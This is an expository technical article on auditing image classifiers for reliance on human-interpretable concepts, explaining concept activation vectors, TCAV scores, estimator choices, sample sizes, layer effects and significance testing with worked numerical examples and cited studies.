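# Measuring how far image classifiers depend on human-interpretable concepts

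## What it means for a classifier to depend on a concept

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "zebra", to a photograph. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train them by adjusting millions of numbers inside the network until its labels agree with those that people gave to a large set of photographs, rather than by writing rules for recognising a cow. Training rewards a correct label regardless of which properties of the image led to it. Measuring concept dependence is an attempt to identify those properties after training, in terms that a person can check. A concept is a property that someone can name and illustrate with example images, such as stripes, eyeglasses or grass.

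A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a cow in a pasture "cow" may be relying on the animal, the pasture or both, and we cannot tell which from the photograph alone. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave an early illustration with a commercial image tagger. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". Another seaside picture of a cow got "mammal" at 0.96 but again not "cow". These three photographs are weak evidence because they also differ in pose and lighting, but a controlled experiment found the same pattern. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto less and less fitting backgrounds, and accuracy fell in all 35 models they tested.

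Grass is the standard example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when the stars and moons swapped positions. A test set from the same source as the training set therefore cannot expose a shortcut. Depending on a concept is not always a fault, since a zebra classifier should respond to stripes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that which decision rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer.

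### From pixels to a label

A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers, typically three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and this new list is called the layer's activation for that image. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A final step turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. With logits of 4 for "cow", 2 for "sheep" and 1 for "dog", the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the sheep logit rises to 4, the probability of "cow" drops to 0.49 even though the cow logit is unchanged. For this reason, many measures use logits rather than probabilities.

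A gradient lists how fast the output changes when each input number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. We can take the gradient of the cow logit with respect to the pixels or with respect to the activation at some layer. A concept such as grass seldom corresponds to a single number in the activation, so the useful quantity is the directional derivative, which is the rate of change along a direction that mixes several numbers.

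Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the rest of the network computes the cow logit as h = 6a₁ − a₁² + 2a₂. The gradient is (6 − 2a₁, 2). For a photograph with activation (1, 1), the logit is 7 and the gradient is (4, 2). Let the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, stand for "more grass". The directional derivative is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0, so a step of 0.1 in that direction should raise the logit by about 0.4. The logit actually rises from 7 to 7.396.

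Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call this number the conceptual sensitivity. They write it as S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the activation for image x, h maps the activation to the class logit, and v is the concept's direction. They estimate v from images with and without the concept and call it a concept activation vector.

### Four questions inside one

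"Did it use the grass?" runs together at least four questions, and each has its own instrument.

| Question | What one examines |
|---|---|
| Location: where in the image does the evidence lie? | An attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by its contribution to one prediction |
| Readability: can one read the concept off the activation? | The accuracy of a simple classifier that sorts activations into "grass" and "no grass" |
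| Sensitivity: does the class score respond to the concept's direction? | The directional derivative of the logit |
| Reliance: would the output change if the concept changed and everything else stayed the same? | The outputs for a photograph and for an edited copy |

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Suppose an attribution map puts most of its weight on the lower half of the cow photograph, where the pasture is. The evidence then lies in grass pixels, but the network may be responding to any patch of strong green, with the same activation for a lawn as for a billiard cloth. If so, the activation could not distinguish grass from other green surfaces, however accurate the map. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) encountered this ambiguity with a bird classifier in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*.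 Their map for the label "Northern Flicker" highlighted the bird's head, above all a black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape had mattered. Maps for other birds almost always highlighted the head or upper body too.

Even if the activation separates grass from billiard cloth perfectly, the later layers may give the difference no weight. In the two-number network, this happens if the grass direction is roughly (0.45, −0.89). More grass then changes the activation but barely changes the cow logit.

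Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, produced a real case with composite images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a coat or a dress. The garment determined the label, but in training the digit always agreed with it. When the halves disagreed at test time, accuracy in the worst group was 0%, so the network's decisions depended on the digit. Yet a simple classifier trained on the same network's activations could tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. Bersch and colleagues found a related failure in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines their evidence to classify it. In some wrong predictions, many individual patches indicated the correct object, but the combined decision did not.

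The answer can also vary with the layer. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, pasted a microscope-lens artifact into skin photographs and tested a cancer classifier that had been trained without it. The early layers encoded the artifact because it was present in the images, but the later layers filtered it out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a similar result from neuroscience, in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

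A classifier can be sensitive to a concept without relying on it, and this case is harder to spot. Suppose the cow logit does rise along the grass direction. If erasing the grass lowers that logit from 9 to 7 while the sheep logit is 3, the label is still "cow" because the head and legs provide enough evidence. Such redundancy is common. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes searching 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, for minimal regions that on their own preserve at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such region, even when two regions could share at most one of the 49 patches in the grid.

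A concept can get a high TCAV score even when the classifier's predictions don't depend on it. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier trained to tell horizontal from vertical bars, where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network learned to use orientation alone, and switching a bar's colour didn't change its prediction. The TCAV score for colour, which is the share of a class's images with positive conceptual sensitivity, was still 1.0, the maximum. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused this. A direction learned from green bars that were mostly vertical would point towards "vertical" as much as towards "green".

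A classifier can also depend on a concept even when its sensitivity to that concept is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, because the function is flat above x = 1. At x = 0 the output is 0. Similarly, if a field of grass has raised the cow logit to such a plateau, adding or removing a little grass doesn't change the logit, but removing all of it may change the predicted label.

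### One photograph or a whole class

Conceptual sensitivity and attribution maps are local, meaning that each describes one prediction. A global measure describes a class, usually by pooling local results. In the two-number network, a second photograph with activation (5, 1) has the gradient (−4, 2), so its sensitivity to grass is −0.8, compared with 4.0 for the first. The average is 1.6 and half the values are positive, but neither figure shows that the sensitivity is strongly positive for one photograph and slightly negative for the other.

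Someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier needs the global answer. Goyal and colleagues point out that global answers are more prone to error than answers about a single image, because concepts that occur together across many images become hard to tell apart. In *OCCAM*, Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) delete a concept from one image at a time, record the drop in the class score, and then aggregate the drops over images to get a global answer.

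### Association and intervention

Photographs with grass differ from photographs without it in much besides grass. They tend to show daylight, open country and grazing animals. Comparing the two groups yields an association. An intervention takes one photograph, replaces the grass and leaves the cow alone. Goyal and colleagues define the causal effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f as

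E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)],

where E is an average over images and "do", a notation from causal inference, means that someone sets the concept by hand instead of selecting images that happen to have it. In their example, bicycles and cars appear together with a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that finds bicycles without any help from cars can still seem to depend on them.

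Conceptual sensitivity falls between the two because it intervenes by shifting the activation, but along a direction that comes from association. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) classifies TCAV as associative, and both the coloured bars and the skin photographs support this. Rane and colleagues kept the classifier trained without the microscope artifact unchanged and raised the artifact's correlation with melanoma in the audit images from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that a readability test assigned to the artifact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total over all concepts and classes.

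### Two descriptions of the same evidence

A concept can affect a classifier only through the image, as Goyal and colleagues note, although researchers often present pixel explanations and concept explanations as competitors. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) explain in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. Removing the grass from a photograph requires changing pixels, but one can change many pixels, for instance by brightening the meadow, without removing the grass.

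"The lower half of the image" and "the grass" can thus describe the same evidence, but a region doesn't specify what it depicts, and a concept may not have its own region. Night-time, for example, affects every pixel. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, tries to combine regions and concepts in a concept dependency score, assuming that a decision that depends on a concept will draw on the same regions as the concept. This is plausible for grass but doubtful for night-time. Even for grass, a shared region does not establish that the label would change if the grass were removed.

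### What an auditor has to fix first

An auditor (anyone who measures a trained model's use of concepts) must first specify the model and, if the method reads activations, the layer. The auditor must also specify the class and whether to track its logit, its probability or only the predicted label.

The concept and the images are both hard to define precisely. "Grass" means whatever the chosen example images have in common, which could be lawns or hayfields. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports that three explanation methods, including TCAV, gave very different explanations of the same scene classifier when the labelled images came from a different dataset. Because this difference came from the images, a better method would not by itself remove it.

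"Depend" can mean that the concept is necessary, so that removing it changes the label, or that it is sufficient, so that the label stays the same when everything else is masked. Sufficiency is easily lost when more of the image is shown. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) shows a set of pixels that is enough for the label "ladybug", but adding 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "adolescent newt".

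How necessary a concept appears to be depends on what replaces it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared in front of water and landbirds always in front of land. On test images that included the opposite pairings, accuracy in the worst group was 38.4%, but it was 94% when the background was plain grey. The classifier often followed the background when it conflicted with the bird, yet could usually identify the bird without it. An auditor who replaces the background with grey will therefore report less reliance on it than one who swaps in the wrong habitat.

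The auditor also has to define "everything else the same". In a face example from *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), changing a person from young to old also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, and the auditor has to decide whether the intervention includes those changes. For the cow, one question precise enough to measure is how far this network's cow logit falls, on average across these 500 photographs of cows on pasture, when sand replaces the grass and every pixel of the animal stays the same.

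## Building a concept activation vector

A trained network does not come with a list of concept directions, so an auditor has to estimate each concept activation vector (CAV) from example images, and any error in it carries over to every score computed from it. Kim and colleagues introduced the procedure, which leaves the classifier unchanged:

1. Collect concept examples (photographs with grass) and contrast examples (photographs without it). They need not come from the classifier's training data.
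2. Choose a layer.
3. Run every image through the network and record the layer's activation as one long list. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, produces 2,048 numbers at each of 7 × 7 positions, or 100,352 in all.
4. Estimate the direction that leads from the contrast activations to the concept activations, and scale it to length one.
5. Check the direction on images that played no part in step 4.

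### Estimating the direction

Write a for an activation and t for its label, with t = 1 for concept examples and t = −1 for contrast examples. Kim and colleagues fit a linear classifier, that is, weights w and an offset b that make w · a + b positive for concept examples and negative for contrast examples. Logistic regression finds them by minimising

Σ log(1 + exp(−t(w · a + b))) + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the example images and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The other common choice, a linear support vector machine (SVM), looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets. In both cases the CAV is the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it: v = w/‖w‖.

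A simpler estimator subtracts the average activation of the contrast examples, m₋, from that of the concept examples, m₊:

v ∝ m₊ − m₋.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this difference of means PatternCAV. They derive it as the best linear prediction of the activation from the label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activation. PatternCAV has no penalty to tune.

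*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean of all the examples, m, from the mean of the concept examples, m₊, so that v ∝ m₊ − m. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the difference of means, m₊ − m₋, multiplied by n₋/(n₊ + n₋), where m₋ is the mean of the contrast examples and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of concept and contrast examples. This follows because m is a weighted average of m₊ and m₋. FastCAV and PatternCAV are therefore the same vector once scaled to length one, so the choice is between a classifier's normal and the difference of means.

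### A distractor in two dimensions

Suppose a layer produces two numbers. Grass adds 2 to the first and does not change the second. Sunshine adds 3 to both, and an overcast sky subtracts 3 from both. Sunshine is a distractor, Pahde and colleagues' term for a signal in the activation that is unrelated to the concept label.

| Photograph | Activation | Position along (1, 0) | Position along (0.71, −0.71) |
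|---|---|---|---|
| No grass, overcast | (−3, −3) | −3 | 0 |
| No grass, sunny | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Grass, overcast | (−1, −3) | −1 | 1.41 |
| Grass, sunny | (5, 3) | 5 | 1.41 |

The two grass photographs average (2, 0) and the other two average (0, 0). The difference of means points along (1, 0), exactly the direction in which adding grass changes the activations. But this direction sorts the photographs poorly, since a threshold halfway between the means puts two of the four on the wrong side, because sunshine changes the first number more than grass does.

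An SVM finds the direction (0.71, −0.71), which separates all four photographs because subtracting the second number cancels the effect of sunshine. This direction is 45 degrees away from the direction in which grass changes the numbers. Its negative second entry does not mean that grass lowers the second number.

The discrepancy can reverse a conclusion. In the two-number network above, the cow logit is h = 6a₁ − a₁² + 2a₂. For a photograph with activation (2.5, 1), the gradient is (1, 2), so the conceptual sensitivity is 1 with the difference of means and −0.71 with the SVM's normal. A little more grass would move the first number from 2.5 to 2.6 and raise the logit by 0.09, so the difference of means has the right sign here.

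A stronger penalty on the weights brings the two estimates closer together. Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares with the penalty λ‖w‖², and for these four photographs its normal is proportional to (36 + λ, −36). The angle to the grass direction is 45 degrees at λ = 0, 27 degrees at λ = 36 and 5 degrees at λ = 360. Schnoor and colleagues show more generally that ridge regression gives the difference of means when the sets are the same size and the penalty is large.

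The difference of means ignores a distractor only when the distractor is equally common in both sets. If three quarters of the grass photographs are sunny but only half of the others are, the means differ by (3.5, 1.5), so the direction meant to represent grass partly represents sunshine. The SVM's normal does not change. Balancing the examples therefore matters more with the difference of means than with an SVM.

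### The estimators on real networks

Pahde and colleagues tested alignment using pairs of images that differed only in the concept, so that the change in activation within a pair gave the true direction. They stamped dates on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped body parts on computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's normal was, but the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The SVM is therefore better suited to testing whether a concept can be read from the activations, and the difference of means to measuring sensitivity to the concept.

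The same team also fine-tuned skin classifiers to ignore the date stamp by penalising sensitivity along its CAV. In VGG16, the stamp's share of the attribution map fell from 62% to 55% when the CAV was the SVM's normal, and to 26% when it was the difference of means. In two other architectures, neither CAV changed that share by more than three percentage points, so using the better CAV did not always make the fine-tuning more effective.

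Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the estimators on larger networks, with 60 concept examples and 60 random contrast images per CAV. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across seven networks, the average similarity between FastCAV and the SVM's normal was 0.81 to 0.90, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. In theory, the two directions are identical when both sets of activations follow bell curves with the same spread in every direction and the activation has far more entries than there are images. The example above does not meet the equal-spread condition because of sunshine.

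FastCAV was also 46 times faster than the SVM on average. In ResNet-50, it took 1.1 seconds per CAV, compared with 135 for the SVM. FastCAVs computed from the same concept examples but 30 different draws of contrast images had an average similarity of 0.82 to one another, compared with 0.40 for the SVM's CAVs. Part of the SVM's variation comes from its randomised fitting procedure.

### Checking the direction

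Accuracy is a useful check on a CAV only when it is measured on held-out images. With 120 training images and 100,352 numbers per image, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, whatever they show. Kim and colleagues warn that even two sets of random images yield a CAV. On held-out sets of equal size, guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) restricts its main analysis to CAVs that reached at least 90%.

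High accuracy does not establish what a CAV encodes. To check, Kim and colleagues suggest sorting new images by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. When they sorted striped images by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs contained many suits and ties. If billiard tables rank as high as meadows when images are sorted by a CAV for "grass", the CAV probably encodes green.

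A vector's accuracy also does not always show whether its direction is correct. For the four photographs above, the correct direction sorts no better than chance. The paired images of Pahde and colleagues test the direction more directly, provided that the auditor can add the concept to a photograph or remove it.

### How many examples

A new draw of examples gives a slightly different CAV. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) measured this variability as the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries. They kept the concept examples fixed and fitted 50 CAVs at each sample size N, from 10 to 300, using a new draw of N random contrast images for each CAV. The variance fell roughly as 1/N in four image classifiers, and also in models of text and tables. Halving the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, therefore takes about four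 times as many contrast images.

Schnoor and colleagues let both sets vary. For the difference of means, the variance is then

s₊/n₊ + s₋/n₋,

where s₊ and s₋ are the summed variances of the activation's entries within each set. Suppose both equal 60. With 30 images of each kind the CAV's variance is 4. Raising the number of contrast images to 300 brings it down to 2.2, and no number of them can bring it below 2. Sixty images of each kind also give 2. Contrast images are usually cheap and concept images scarce, so it is tempting to add only the former, but the gain soon runs out.

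In practice, the image sets are small. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with 30 images from a search engine. Wenkmann and Garreau report that Broden, a labelled collection from which many researchers take their concepts, has about 50 images for a typical concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues varied the size of both sets on three networks and recommend at least 60 images per concept, because accuracy stayed high from about that number upwards. For a stable CAV, Wenkmann and Garreau advise using the difference of means with as many contrast images as the computing budget allows.

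These numbers don't automatically carry over to other setups, because the variance at a given N depends on the layer and the software settings. An auditor can measure the variance by redrawing both sets several times and comparing the CAVs. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) explains that a stable CAV does not guarantee a stable TCAV score, which counts only the signs of sensitivities.

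### Which examples

Larger sets reduce random error but cannot correct for a collection that shows the concept in an unusual way. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* gave the standard demonstration on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The researchers estimated CAVs for 32 concepts twice, once from ADE20k (19,733 labelled images) and once from Pascal (10,103). Given one image with the concept and one without, the ADE20k CAVs ranked the pair correctly about 92% of the time and the Pascal CAVs about 88%. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was only about 0.08, and for "rock" it was −0.02.

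The researchers suspect that the disagreement comes from differences in what the collections contain. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Some of the disagreement may instead be estimation noise, since SVM normals in ResNet-50 reached a similarity of just 0.40 when only the contrast images changed. In either case, the advice is to use examples that resemble the classifier's training data.

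The researchers also questioned whether some concepts should be used at all. Linear classifiers had a median score of 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes those concepts were supposed to explain, where 100% is perfect detection. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect than a bathroom. It is hard to believe that a network recognises the room through objects it represents less well, and the researchers recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn.

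Contrast examples deserve as much thought as concept examples, because the CAV is a difference between the two. If the contrast examples are random photographs, a grass CAV represents "grass rather than an average scene". Using beaches instead makes it "grass rather than sand", which better suits an audit of what happens when sand replaces the pasture. Kim and colleagues call a CAV between two named concepts a relative CAV. Schnoor and colleagues regard the contrast set as a weakness that someone could exploit. On a small image classifier, they manipulated a CAV to push the sensitivities of chosen classes towards the sign they wanted.

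Choosing contrast images can be hard, as Nicolson and colleagues found with a melanoma classifier. They built CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, using 70 images per concept. The CAVs were only 50 to 65% accurate with random skin images as contrast, and 60 to 75% accurate with images in which an expert had marked the feature as absent. With the second set, however, the CAVs for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" were each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine similarity of 0.11, when they should have pointed in opposing directions. This was probably because both CAVs used the same contrast images, so both pointed partly towards "vessels visible". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither version could support a meaningful TCAV score for the medical concepts.

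### Which layer

Simple concepts such as colours are usually readable from early layers, while shapes and objects become readable in later ones. Nicolson and colleagues prefer layers near the output, where accuracy tends to be higher, but exclude any layer with only linear steps after it. The gradient of the logit at such a layer is the same for every image, so all sensitivities have the same sign and a single CAV's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

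CAVs for the same concept in two different layers are not interchangeable. For example, adding 0.5 to one entry of an activation just before a ReLU raises the output by 0.5 if the entry was 1, but leaves it at zero if the entry was −2. No single vector added in the next layer can reproduce both results. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two CAVs can have the same effect for every image only if the layers between them compute a linear function, possibly with a periodic function added. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition.

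The team then measured how much this matters, partly on Elements, a synthetic dataset in which every image contains four coloured and textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the CAVs in both layers were more than 93% accurate. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, the concept "stripes" appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but no consistent effect in earlier ones. Across 6 classes and 16 concepts in that network, the layers disagreed completely in only 2.1% of cases, but in 14% no more than three quarters of them agreed on the sign of the influence. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend building CAVs in several layers, and a result that holds in only one layer deserves little confidence.

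### Neighbouring concepts and positions

A CAV is named after the concept in its examples but may also encode other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and produced it deliberately by training networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were independent, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the two CAVs were slightly similar. In the third, all triangles and no other shapes were red, and the two CAVs were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for one concept.

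In the second version, "red" also got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition does not involve colour. The researchers infer that the network probably did not use red, because it classified all 2,374 test images of that class correctly. But this result suggests only that the network can classify these images without red. Red could still raise the logit, since it perfectly predicted a triangle in that training set.

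Concepts that exclude each other also become entangled. The CAVs for different colours often had negative similarities, so "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". The recommended check is to tabulate the cosine similarities between the CAVs of related concepts and compare them with what the concepts mean. For the cow classifier, the table might include grass, trees, sky, sand and sheep. If the grass and sheep CAVs nearly coincide, the auditor cannot tell from them which of the two concepts matters.

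A CAV can encode position in the image in the same way. In a convolutional layer, each entry of the CAV corresponds to a grid location, so one can map the norm of the entries at each location. When the concept examples had stripes only on one side, the map was close to zero on the other, so the gradients there contributed little to the sensitivity. Photographs of pasture have most of their grass in the lower half, so a CAV built from them may largely miss a green hillside behind the animal.

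Nicolson and colleagues recommend drawing this map for every CAV. In the melanoma study, the map showed "dark borders" concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the CAV more accurate but left the map almost as lopsided, which suggests that the network itself encodes the border unevenly.

### When one direction is not enough

All these estimators assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that training doesn't guarantee this, because the network learns to separate classes without concept labels. They illustrate the point with stripes and four animals. If the tiger is at (1, 1), the zebra at (−1, −1), the lion at (1, −1) and the cow at (−1, 1), a straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so a linear last layer can classify them all. But no straight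 line separates the striped tiger and zebra from the plain lion and cow, and the difference between the two pairs' means is zero.

Their alternative is a concept activation region, the part of activation space in which concept examples are denser than contrast examples. They define the density at a point a as

ρ(a) = average of κ(a, a₊) − average of κ(a, a₋),

where a₊ and a₋ run over the concept and contrast activations and κ is a kernel, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. With κ(a, a′) = exp(−‖a − a′‖²), the density is about 0.48 at the tiger and the zebra and −0.48 at the lion and the cow. The region is wherever ρ is positive. In practice Crabbé and van der Schaar approximate it with an SVM that uses the kernel and can therefore draw curved boundaries.

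With 200 concept and 200 contrast examples, these curved classifiers were substantially more accurate on held-out data than linear ones, especially in the later layers. But they take more computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau found that this time grows with the square of the number of contrast examples, whereas for the CAV estimators it grows in proportion to that number.

Crabbé and van der Schaar score a class by the share of its images whose activations fall inside the concept's region. On photographs of birds, this score had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of images in which people had marked the concept, compared with 0.52 for the TCAV score. The region-based score measures whether the concept can be read from the activations, not whether the classifier uses it. If most cow photographs contain grass, the class "cow" will score high for grass even if the later layers don't use it.

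An auditor who wants sensitivities can still use the curved classifier to check whether one CAV is enough. If the curved classifier is much more accurate than the linear one on held-out images, the concept probably occupies several clusters. For example, separate CAVs for lawns and hayfields may then describe grass better than a single CAV.

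## Testing whether a class is sensitive to the concept

Conceptual sensitivity, S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, measures how the cow logit responds to grass for one photograph, x. The CAV for grass, v, does not show this by itself. To compute S(x), an auditor runs the photograph through the network, backpropagates from the cow logit to get its gradient at the chosen layer, and takes the dot product of that gradient with v.

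Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), scores a whole class by the share of its images with S(x) > 0.

### Five photographs

In the two-number network, the cow logit is h = 6a₁ − a₁² + 2a₂. The grass direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the sensitivity to grass is 5.2 − 1.2a₁. The table gives this sensitivity for five cow photographs, both for this network and for a second classifier whose cow logit is h/100.

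| Activation | Sensitivity with logit h | Sensitivity with logit h/100 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4.0 | 0.040 |
| (2, 1) | 2.8 | 0.028 |
| (3, 1) | 1.6 | 0.016 |
| (4, 1) | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| (5, 1) | −0.8 | −0.008 |
| **Average** | 1.6 | 0.016 |
| **TCAV score** | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Four of the five values are positive in both columns, so both classifiers score 0.8. But a step of 0.1 towards grass raises the logit by about 0.16 on average in the first classifier and by about 0.0016 in the second. The score can even be high when the average sensitivity is negative. If four photographs had a sensitivity of 0.1 and the fifth had −10, the score would still be 0.8, although the average would be −1.92.

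This happens with real networks too. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, from which it could learn nothing useful about the disease. Its logits barely varied between images, with a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the real melanoma classifiers, but its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the median for the real ones. Kim and colleagues mention that a score could use the magnitudes as well as the signs, and several later scores do.

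### Comparing the score with random directions

A high score is weak evidence on its own, because a CAV built from two sets of random images can also produce one. Photographs of the same class often have similar gradients, so a random direction that raises the logit for one cow photograph may raise it for most of the others. Swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, provided that no sensitivity is exactly zero. Random CAVs should therefore score about 0.5 on average, even if few individual scores are close to 0.5.

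Kim and colleagues keep the concept examples, redraw the contrast images, typically 500 times, and compute a CAV and a score each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. Nicolson and colleagues use 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs built from pairs of random sets. Their test statistic is Welch's

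t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m, s and n are the average, standard deviation and number of the scores, with subscript 1 for the concept CAVs and 2 for the random ones. Suppose 30 grass CAVs have an average score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.15, while 30 random CAVs have 0.5 and 0.25. Then t is about 5.6, well above the 2.7 or so needed for significance at the 1% level, which is the threshold Nicolson and colleagues use. Their version also works when the random CAVs do not average exactly 0.5.

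The test removes some spurious results. In GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, Kim and colleagues found a layer in which "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the result was not significant. Among the CAVs that passed the test, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

But a statistically significant deviation from 0.5 can be small, because an auditor can make almost any deviation significant by adding runs. For example, if the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a t-test against 0.5 gives t = 1.6 with 30 runs and t = 6.7 with 500. The score therefore matters as much as the p-value.

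The test also covers only the variation from the contrast images. The concept examples are the same in every run, so if all the grass photographs are sunny, every CAV will point partly towards sunshine, and the scores may be consistent because of the sunshine rather than the grass. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) shows that tampered concept examples can also distort the score.

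### What scores near 0, 0.5 and 1 mean

| Score | Usual reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | A small step towards the concept raises the logit for nearly every image in the class | All the increases are tiny, or the CAV also encodes a correlated concept |
| Near 0.5 | The concept has no consistent effect | It strongly raises the logit for half the images and strongly lowers it for the rest |
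| Near 0 | A small step towards the concept lowers the logit for nearly every image | The gradients are zero |

A score near 0 is the easiest to misread because, as Schnoor and colleagues point out in *α-TCAV*, zero and negative sensitivities count the same. If the cow logit is locally flat at every photograph, the score is 0 even though removing all the grass might change the label. Listing the sensitivities, or at least counting the zeros separately, would distinguish this case from one where the sensitivities are negative.

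A score is more convincing when it fits the classifier's errors. Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. For level 1, aneurysms had a fairly high score, although doctors associate them with a more severe grade. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, as one would expect if it gave aneurysms too much weight. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would want to reduce that weight.

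### An experiment with captions

To test TCAV, Kim and colleagues needed networks whose use of a concept they could establish in another way. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. With no noise, the caption always named the class, such as "cab". With 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each at a different noise level between 0 and 100%.

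A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both. To estimate which, the researchers measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. If accuracy remained high, they concluded that the network had used the picture. They then built an image CAV from each class's photographs and a caption CAV from captioned images in which they had randomly shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

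For cabs, accuracy without captions was high at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high too. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption and others more on the picture. As more noise made the captions less useful, both accuracy without captions and the score for the image concept rose. Kim and colleagues concluded that the score closely matched the ground truth.

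They rightly call this ground truth approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the picture is sufficient, but the network may still use the caption when there is one. Putting the word "cucumber" on a picture of a cab would have tested that directly. The experiment also covers only two classes in four networks. Captions are also easier to separate from the rest of an image than grass is.

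The researchers also showed attribution maps for two of the networks to 50 people recruited online, who rated how important the picture and the caption were. The ratings identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is evidence that laypeople find such maps hard to interpret, but the experiment didn't test whether they find TCAV scores easier.

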